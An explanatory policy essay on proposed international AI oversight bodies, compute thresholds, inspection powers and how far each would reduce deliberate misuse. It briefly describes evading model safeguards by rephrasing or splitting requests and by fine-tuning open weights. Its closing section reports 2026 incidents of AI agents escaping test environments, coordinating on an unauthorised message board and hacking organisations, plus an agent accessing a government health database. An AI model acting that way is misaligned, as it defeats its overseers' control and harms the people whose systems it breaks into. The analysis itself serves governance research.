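# Global oversight bodies for AI development: what they could do and whether they would reduce misuse

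## What a global oversight body is and what counts as misuse

Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed global bodies to oversee AI development, most often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. No AI body with powers of inspection exists yet. Whether such a body would make people less likely to deliberately cause serious harm with AI depends on what it could do and on the type of harm, and the proposals differ widely on both.

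An oversight body is an international organisation with a standing mandate to set rules for advanced AI development, check compliance with them, or report on the development itself. Its members may be governments alone or governments together with companies and civil society. The definition covers both a panel of scientists that publishes a yearly assessment and an inspectorate that can enter data centres. It excludes summits because they have no standing mandate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to check compliance. Countries may report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. An organisation may review whether each country has adopted good rules and enforces them, which is roughly how the International Civil Aviation Organization works. Or inspectors may look for large data centres and go inside.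 Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everything from fraud with cloned voices to making biological weapons, but the case for international oversight rests on the most severe of these harms, namely weapons capable of mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The evidence for these is uneven. Criminal groups and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. On weapons, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It remained hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

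Loss of control is a different danger from misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. The two can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to undermine human control, and one body might well address both. Ho and colleagues list precautions that help prevent both accidents and misuse, such as assessing risks before training or release, protecting the model against theft, and monitoring it afterwards. But a developer who fears losing control of a model has its own reasons to want the fault found, whereas someone planning an attack will hide the model from inspectors. A body could therefore do a great deal to prevent accidents by careless developers while doing very little to stop malicious ones, so an argument that it would prevent accidents does not by itself show that it would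 reduce misuse.

### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

Most proposals focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition. The wording companies adopted at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 refers to highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under any such definition, a model stops being a frontier model once better ones overtake it, even though it can still do everything it could do before.

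An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes so much arithmetic that developers use specialised chips that perform many calculations at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which favours housing them together in large data centres, although techniques for spreading a run over several sites are improving. The computing for one frontier run cost about $500 million at the time of their assessment, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. Few organisations can afford that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a handful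 of companies make such runs, each once or twice a year.

This processing work is usually called compute, and its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The similar terms FLOPS and FLOP/s mean floating-point operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP to count the calculations in a training run and FLOP per second to measure how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work.

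An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a single chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that recurs in regulation. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

Chips in such numbers are harder to overlook than code and ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking them because their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Because chips can be tracked, many rules for advanced AI begin with a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the FLOP used in training, with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny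 to whoever exceeds it.

The consequences of crossing a threshold differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, four of which name a threshold. It distinguishes strict thresholds, above which the activity is forbidden, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Alongside those in existing and former law, the proposed thresholds span a factor of 100,000.

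| Training compute | Where the line appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Lowest regulated threshold in the proposals | Licence or monitoring |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Lowest strict threshold in the proposals | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | European Union's AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Former US Executive Order 14110 | Developer reports to the government |
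| 10²⁷ FLOP | Highest strict threshold in the proposals | Ban |

One of the proposals would forbid training at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law only adds obligations. This disagreement suggests that nobody knows where danger begins, and a compute threshold cannot settle the question because compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months while legal thresholds have stayed the same, so more and more models cross them. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little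 over two years, or in about fifteen months at sixfold.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties on inference, the running of a finished model, even though a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model. Thresholds are still useful for identifying the few largest projects while placing little burden on everyone else, but the largest projects are not necessarily the malicious ones.

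### Three kinds of misuse

How much any of this machinery matters depends on how the misuser comes by the model.

In secret development, a state, a company or another organised group builds a dangerous system and hides it from the oversight body. If the system is a frontier model, the project needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity, and staff who may reveal it. Compute thresholds, chip tracking and inspections all apply to this case, which most proposals for an inspectorate focus on.

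Someone who misuses a hosted model needs none of those things, only an account or a job at the developer, because someone else has built the model and runs it on their own computers. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, so a handful of dangerous requests would not visibly change any data centre's activity. The barriers to this misuse are the developer's own safeguards: refusals built into the model, filters, account checks and monitoring. Users can sometimes defeat these by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. An insider may not face them, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know particularly little about the systems that companies use internally. An oversight body could address this kind of misuse only through the developer, for instance by setting a standard for safeguards and testing whether they work.

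The remaining kind is misuse of a model whose weights are outside the developer's control. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and thieves could steal the weights of a closed one, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards by further training and use the model unmonitored. Nobody can recall the copies, so an oversight body can do little about this misuse unless it acts before the release or theft. In December 2025, leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that worries governments in a closed model may soon be available in an open-weight one.

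Some real cases will not fit these categories neatly. A group might download an open-weight model and secretly train it further for a harmful purpose, which is a kind of secret development but uses a small fraction of the compute. Bengio and colleagues mention a DeepSeek model that learned from the outputs of a more powerful one in a fine-tuning run that reportedly cost about $10,000. Monitoring for clusters of 29,000 chips would not detect a run that small.

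### How a body could lower the risk

An oversight body might make misuse less likely or less damaging in three ways, which I will call denial, deterrence and information.

Denial means the project cannot get what it needs, such as chips or the weights of a capable model. Deterrence means people who could go ahead decide against it for fear of being caught. Information covers warnings, shared standards and norms, which help others prepare or behave better.

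Denial does not strictly require a global body. Export controls on chips already operate without one, and Scher and Thiergart concede that if the United States kept its lead through strong controls and very strong security around model weights, domestic regulation might be enough, at least in the short term. A new body should be credited only with what it adds to such measures, for instance by closing routes through countries that apply no controls.

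Providing information is the route that requires the least from governments. Ho and colleagues argue that international standards save national regulators from having to devise their own and put normative pressure on developers to adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an example of what this route can produce without any power to compel. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Such work is unlikely to dissuade a group that wants to cause an epidemic, but it may influence the AI laboratory whose model that group would have used.

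Some routes rely more than others on the body simply existing. Founding one gives governments a place to meet, a common vocabulary and perhaps a norm they would be embarrassed to break. Those effects could arrive before the body hires any inspectors, but they might also provide only reassurance. The powers to track chips, enter buildings and test models affect the likelihood of misuse only if the body holds and uses them. Evidence that a body with strong powers would work is therefore not evidence that a weaker one with a similar name would.

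Deterrence depends most heavily on the body's powers, because it requires four things: a rule, a way to detect violations, a finding that others believe, and a response. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observing that malicious actors may care little for rules that nobody enforces, and that timely enforcement depends on verification, which means checking that all parties are doing what they agreed to do.

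A rule has to address the danger it is meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors might prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train without showing that this limit addresses the policy concern behind it. Detecting violations requires both confirming that declared work is what its owner claims and making sure that no large undeclared work is going on elsewhere. Present law offers little help with either, since the regimes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines all rely on figures that developers report about themselves.

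Whoever finds a violation must then persuade other governments that it happened. An intelligence agency may be certain of what it has seen but unable to show its evidence, and Baker and colleagues list the difficulty this creates for third parties among the drawbacks of relying on national intelligence. Finally, the response must impose losses on the violator greater than what it expected to gain from the project.

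Detecting a violation, convincing other governments of it, and getting them to act can each fail separately, so each needs examining. The chances of failure also compound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors would notice half of all violations, that other governments would believe half of those findings, and that they would act on half of the ones they believed. Only one violator in eight would then face any consequence. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of those odds, which may be far from the true ones. That estimate matters only to those with something to lose, such as a government with trade and alliances at stake, and not to a small group that expects to die in its own attack.

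## The bodies that have been proposed and the powers they would hold

Proposals for overseeing AI range from a panel that only writes reports to a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced models. Governments had a similar argument about atomic energy in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous operations. That plan failed because governments disagreed over who would give up an advantage first and who could be outvoted, and the proposals for AI raise the same disputes.

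### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946. In June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission an International Atomic Development Authority that would hold a monopoly on mining uranium and thorium, refine the ores, own the materials, and build and run the nuclear plants. The United States would give up its atomic weapons if every other country pledged not to make any and accepted inspections backed by sanctions. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a decision to punish a violator.

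Inspection is easier when the authority owns the plants. If only the authority may run a nuclear plant, an inspector who finds one run by anyone else knows it breaks the rules without having to work out what it is for.

The Soviet Union objected that the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and that the UN therefore could not be trusted to run such an authority fairly. It wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons before anyone discussed controls and inspections. In December 1946 it refused to endorse the plan, and talks continued until 1948 without agreement. During the talks, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb and the United States kept producing weapons. Some historians doubt that the American offer was a genuine attempt at cooperation.

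Even a sincere offer would have been hard to agree on because each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and a state that expected to lose most votes had little reason to surrender its veto. An AI body with real power over the leading countries would face the same two problems.

### Panels that assess and report

The weakest proposed body is a scientific panel. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and several others proposed one in 2023, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues describe a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI, through which governments would seek a shared scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them.

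Such a panel would work from published research and whatever companies chose to share. It could decide what its reports conclude, but it could not demand access to a model, enter a data centre or order anyone to stop. Ho and colleagues expect it to struggle even with the reports, because there is little research on advanced AI to draw on and governments may try to politicise the work.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the advice on how to set up a scientific panel on AI. Some researchers recommend several complementary reports with different contributors, because countries have different priorities. They want the United Nations to cover benefits as well as risks so that more governments take part. They also want policymakers involved, as they are in the climate panel, which makes it harder for governments to disown the findings but also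 lets each of them soften the wording. The United Nations committed itself to a scientific panel on AI in 2024, and the General Assembly established it in 2025.

### Certifying whole countries

A body that can refuse to certify a country has more power. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or individual AI projects. The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators and industry, then audit whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so it would mostly receive information about laws and regulators, and trade secrets could stay in the country. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to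 impose any penalties itself.

The organisation could not punish anyone, so participating countries would enforce its certification through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country specialised chips. Aviation already works roughly like this. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

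Trager and colleagues suggest that countries might have to write these trade restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and every government would prefer to leave it to another. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to use political capital to spare the violator. However, the stricter agreement would be harder to launch, and it could collapse if one or two large markets left.

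Their example of what a certified country might require involves three licences:

- Developers would need one for each model above a certain amount of training compute, for instance 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the data, the training procedure and the hardware.
- Companies that train with large amounts of compute would need one for themselves, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
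- Operators of large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 chips, would also need one. They could not supply computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and they would have to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

The duty on data centres matters most for preventing misuse, because a malicious customer would have to get past the operator to obtain a large amount of computing power.

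But the scheme covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for its military or intelligence services, so a government could pursue a secret weapons project and still hold a valid certificate. Trade restrictions also would not worry a group that sells nothing, although they might worry the government of the country where it operates. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

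### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, made the best-known case for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023. Trager and colleagues describe such proposals as putting the monitoring and inspection of all AI activities in one international institution, which would refer violations to the UN Security Council. The institution could therefore inspect and report, but the Council would decide whether to act. Ho and colleagues describe a more gradual version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would begin with standards and help countries adopt them, and might later monitor compliance.

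The main attraction of international inspectors is that they do not work for the country they are inspecting. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to those of an elevator company. A sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would be less convincing. A national regulator checking its own country's leading AI company is in much the same position as that owner.

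Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model would transfer well. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have to enter the laboratories of the most advanced countries, where they might learn about algorithms and training methods that rival states badly want. Inspections could therefore spread the capabilities they were meant to contain. Referrals to the Security Council are also slow and highly politicised, while AI develops quickly. These objections are serious, but the worry about secrets applies mainly to inspectors who study how a model works, because those who only count chips would learn much less that they could leak.

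### A treaty run by national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues would rely largely on organisations that already exist. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a network of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold, for which the proposal gives no number, and revise it as the technology changed. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from malicious use, malfunction or loss of control. If they found that it did, governments would have to pause its development.

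Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Ideally the treaty would apply to military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

This design addresses misuse more directly than the others because someone would examine what a model can do and how well its developer protects it from theft. But it depends heavily on the tests, and the British institute has itself said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology very well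 and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An institute could often be worried without strong enough evidence to justify stopping an expensive project.

An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, a Chinese counterpart would judge Chinese ones, and other institutes would have to accept their results. The treaty provides no vote or appeal if institutes disagree, and it leaves enforcement to governments. A government would therefore have to stop one of its own leading companies on the advice of one of its own agencies. Scholefield and colleagues say that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they do not require this.

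### A prohibition with its own inspectorate

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI systems far more capable than humans would probably escape human control and could cause our extinction, so their draft agreement would stop AI from advancing toward such systems, possibly for decades. They expect a halt to reduce misuse too, but that is not the agreement's main purpose.

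An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy and oversee a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body's divisions would include chip tracking, chip use and research controls. Together, the two bodies would hold far more power than any described so far.

No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance and provide the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying capabilities.

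The agreement would also require governments to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and register it, all within 120 days. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The technical body would also coordinate monitoring of chip factories, and any factory it could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

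Most controversially, governments would ban some research. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would not last without such a ban. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then to maintain the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor clusters as small as about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers.

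The agreement would not take away the models that people already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using the ones with public weights. The agreement could stop future models from making misuse easier, but it would not hinder a group that can do what it wants with an existing open-weight model.

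### One laboratory for the most advanced work

Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals that come close to what Baruch wanted and would give an international body the dangerous work itself. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. A 2023 policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve those above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the limit on the level of risk instead of the amount of compute. They and Bilge would also set a second limit that even the joint laboratory could not cross, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues would lift theirs once adequate safety measures existed.

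Such a laboratory would develop AI itself, so it would not have to extract information from developers. It could decide what to build, whether to release it and who may use it. As with Baruch's authority, any large project elsewhere would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The laboratory would still need chip tracking and inspectors to detect such projects.

Putting the most capable models in one place is also dangerous, because a thief or a malicious employee would know where to look. Scholefield and colleagues decline to exempt an international laboratory from their proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for eventually lifting their proposed ban.

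Two of the institutions that Ho and colleagues describe are a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project, which would bring researchers together to work on safety. Both could influence misuse indirectly, but neither would oversee other developers or prohibit anything.

### What the thresholds would catch

Miotti and Wasil also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which calls for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, one-millionth of the highest ban threshold among the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*. The table converts these thresholds into numbers of chips, again assuming that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed.

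| Threshold | Proposal and consequence | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil: moratorium | Less than 1 | A month's work for one chip |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 3 | Medium-sized runs, but few that hobbyists would start by accident |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of older models; Bilge: joint laboratory only | 29 | Major changes to existing models; under Bilge's treaty, new models as well |
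| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban; Trager and colleagues: licence; Multinational AGI Consortium: joint laboratory only | 290 | New runs as large as those behind DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI, a campaign group: development depends on safety tests; one proposal in *How to Catch a GPU*: ban | 2,900 | Larger runs, but not those behind DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b |
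| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Bilge: ban, even for the joint laboratory | 7,200 | Runs at least five times larger than that of gpt-oss-120b |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Highest ban in *How to Catch a GPU* | 290,000 | Only giant projects |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues: declared and monitored facilities only | Not applicable | Clusters that cost about $500,000 or more in 2025 |
| More than 1,000 chips | Trager and colleagues: licence for the operator | Not applicable | If the chips are H100s, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days |

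The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running somewhat more efficiently than the table assumes, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily but would struggle to break the outright ban.

The choice between a threshold of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP matters for misuse because of open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so a ban above 10²⁴ would have stopped both, but a ban above 10²⁵ would not.

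Even low thresholds could miss a fine-tuning run like the one that reportedly cost about $10,000. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 hours, or roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require a report. Miotti and Wasil's threshold would be low enough to cover such a run, but inspectors would then have to worry about what people do with single chips.

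### Boards that bind companies by contract

Companies, experts and civil society groups can set up an oversight board without a government, and companies can agree by contract to follow its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is an existing example, although it deals with social media. Its members, who include former judges, journalists and academics, review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta has committed to carrying out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may refuse. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, so managers cannot simply cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling.

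The board can rule on a post that someone made with AI, but it cannot inspect Meta's training runs, test a model for dangerous capabilities or prevent a release. An AI board with those powers would need a different contract, under which developers accepted outside testing and agreed in advance to delay a model that failed.

Its membership could be modelled on bodies in other industries. In the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, environmental, social and economic members form three chambers with equal voting power, partly to keep industry from taking over. Trager and colleagues note that private bodies can often act faster than intergovernmental ones but have less legitimacy. For example, many governments complain that they have too little say over the private organisation that manages internet domain names, even though it does parts of its job well.

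A board created by contract would have power only over the developers that sign. It could make a well-known developer's hosted models harder to misuse, perhaps sooner than any treaty could, but a malicious project would not sign up, and a company that came to dislike the contract might not renew it.

### Votes, money and inspectors

Powerful countries may not join a body that can outvote them, but if they control it, weaker countries may not trust it. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give some states more influence: votes weighted by something like economic output, permanent seats on the board, or decisions by consensus, which in practice tend to favour the powerful. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves ten board seats for the countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in atomic technology. An AI body could do the same, and its board would then change as countries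 caught up or fell behind.

Scher and colleagues propose a council that can take initiatives only if both the United States and China agree. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites, so each country could apparently block inspections on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the agreement explicitly protects.

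A related draft treaty does almost the opposite. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and a simple majority could approve a challenge inspection. On paper, this inspectorate would be much stronger, because no country could block an inspection alone. But the Soviet Union rejected a similar arrangement in 1946, and it is hard to see why the United States or China would accept this one today.

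The version with vetoes therefore seems more likely to be created, but it would be weakest against the two countries best able to run a secret project. It would be more effective against everyone else. The permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them, as Trager and colleagues point out, so neither of the two countries would have much reason to protect a terrorist group or a reckless company in a third country.

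The two drafts also differ on who pays. Scher and colleagues would charge only the members of the Executive Council, so at first two governments would supply the entire regular budget, and either could cripple the body by withholding its share. Under the related draft, every member would pay on a scale derived from the United Nations' own, with a minimum and a maximum. The body would then depend less on any one government, and smaller countries would have a better claim to be heard.

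An oversight body might struggle to hire the right staff even if it had enough money. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and the companies under inspection employ many of them. Hiring from those companies brings in expertise but also divided loyalties. Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing board could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. This would help with legitimacy but might make it harder to recruit the few people who understand the newest systems.

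Technical staff at an AI oversight body will learn secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced this problem when it began to use information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few of them see the material, and allowed governments to brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help an AI body too, but they expect leading countries to still withhold some information. A country might also recommend a safety standard without explaining its technical basis, although other governments would then have less reason to follow it.

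Finally, an international body can employ its own inspectors, or countries can send theirs to inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues propose combining the two. The technical body would monitor training runs, but a run above 10²² FLOP could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Neither country would have to trust a third party's judgment, but a university in Brazil would need approval from both countries for a run that three H100s could finish in 100 days, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

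## Whose membership matters and where governments stand

Which countries join an oversight body matters more than how many do, because only a few have much to inspect. Most frontier AI companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their closest rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. The United States also has the most large AI data centres, followed by China. Chip production spans more countries, but a handful of companies dominate it. Nvidia in California designs the chips that most developers want, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

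International inspectors normally need a government's consent to work on its territory. If the United States stayed out of a body, inspectors would have no right to enter American data centres, even if every other country joined. They could still get some information from countries in the chip supply chain. The Dutch government, for example, could report where ASML's chipmaking machines go. But American export law reaches much of this trade, so suppliers might hesitate to share records that the US government wanted to keep private, and China is building its own chip industry. Taiwan is not a UN member and China claims it, so inspectors from a UN body would need an unusual arrangement to enter its factories.

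A body without China would still oversee more frontier development than one without the United States, because most of that development is American. But if either country stayed out, the other would probably commit to less, because neither government has much reason to let foreigners into its laboratories while its main rival's stay closed.

### What the other countries could do alone

Countries that buy AI have some power over the companies that sell it. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a UN summit in Barbados by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something more concrete, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She agreed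 that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a bank in Barbados, and she wanted her government to be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency.

The European Union already imposes legal obligations on companies that offer the largest models in its market, and few developers would want to lose so many customers. A small market such as Barbados could not apply that pressure alone, so a global oversight body would be most useful here if it let small markets set their conditions together.

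Like trade restrictions, however, these conditions would not deter a project that sells nothing, and anyone can publish a model's weights online without market access. A rule about products may also come too late for a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, unless buyers also require safe testing.

Members could also test models together. They can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without the Chinese government's permission, and they can test an American hosted model through an ordinary account. To examine a model before its release, or with its safeguards off, they would need the developer's help, which a company can give voluntarily and later withdraw.

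Even limited testing could uncover weaknesses that developers have neglected. Vukosi Marivate, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at the Barbados summit that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. allAfrica reports that the panel's work found models can also be less safe in such languages. A malicious user can choose the language where a model's safeguards are weakest, so a country that tests models in its own languages may also protect others.

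Incident reports depend even less on the great powers, since a victim can report an intrusion itself. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. But someone has to notice the intrusion first. According to a UN representative cited in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026), high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to such incidents, while low-income countries have six. A body that trained more of these teams would improve everyone's information, whether or not the United States and China took part.

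With only these tools, a body could make some hosted models harder to misuse and spread warnings faster, but it could do almost nothing about secret development by a major power. For example, it could not count the chips in an American or Chinese data centre, or find out whether either country's military was secretly training a model.

### What exists in December 2026

None of the existing international AI bodies can force a developer or a government to give it access. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess existing research on civilian AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel issued a preliminary report in July and has since published shorter briefs on particular subjects. In September it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to The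 Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026).

Governments can discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

The international network of AI security institutes does more technical work. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and several others founded it in 2024, without China, to develop common ways of testing models, and its members have run joint tests. The network has no right of access to any model, so its members depend on their own laws or their agreements with companies for access. It could still make it easier for institutes to trust one another's results, which would help any later body that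 had to persuade governments of a finding.

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) later put the number at 38, and China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (2026) notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories.

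WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's three priorities: helping countries build their AI capacity, matching those that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work. None of these priorities involves inspections, though the founding agreement also mentions reducing risks. The members held their first summit in Beijing in November, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* (2026).

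For now, the organisation could influence misuse only through shared standards and technical help. Many of its members have little AI technology of their own, and SESEC says they might adopt Chinese standards. If those standards included good safeguards, some misuse would become harder. But the organisation also plans to encourage open-source AI, and if that means open weights, people could remove the safeguards.

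### The incidents behind the 2026 push

At the start of 2026 there was little sign of a stronger oversight body. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. By mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for slower development.

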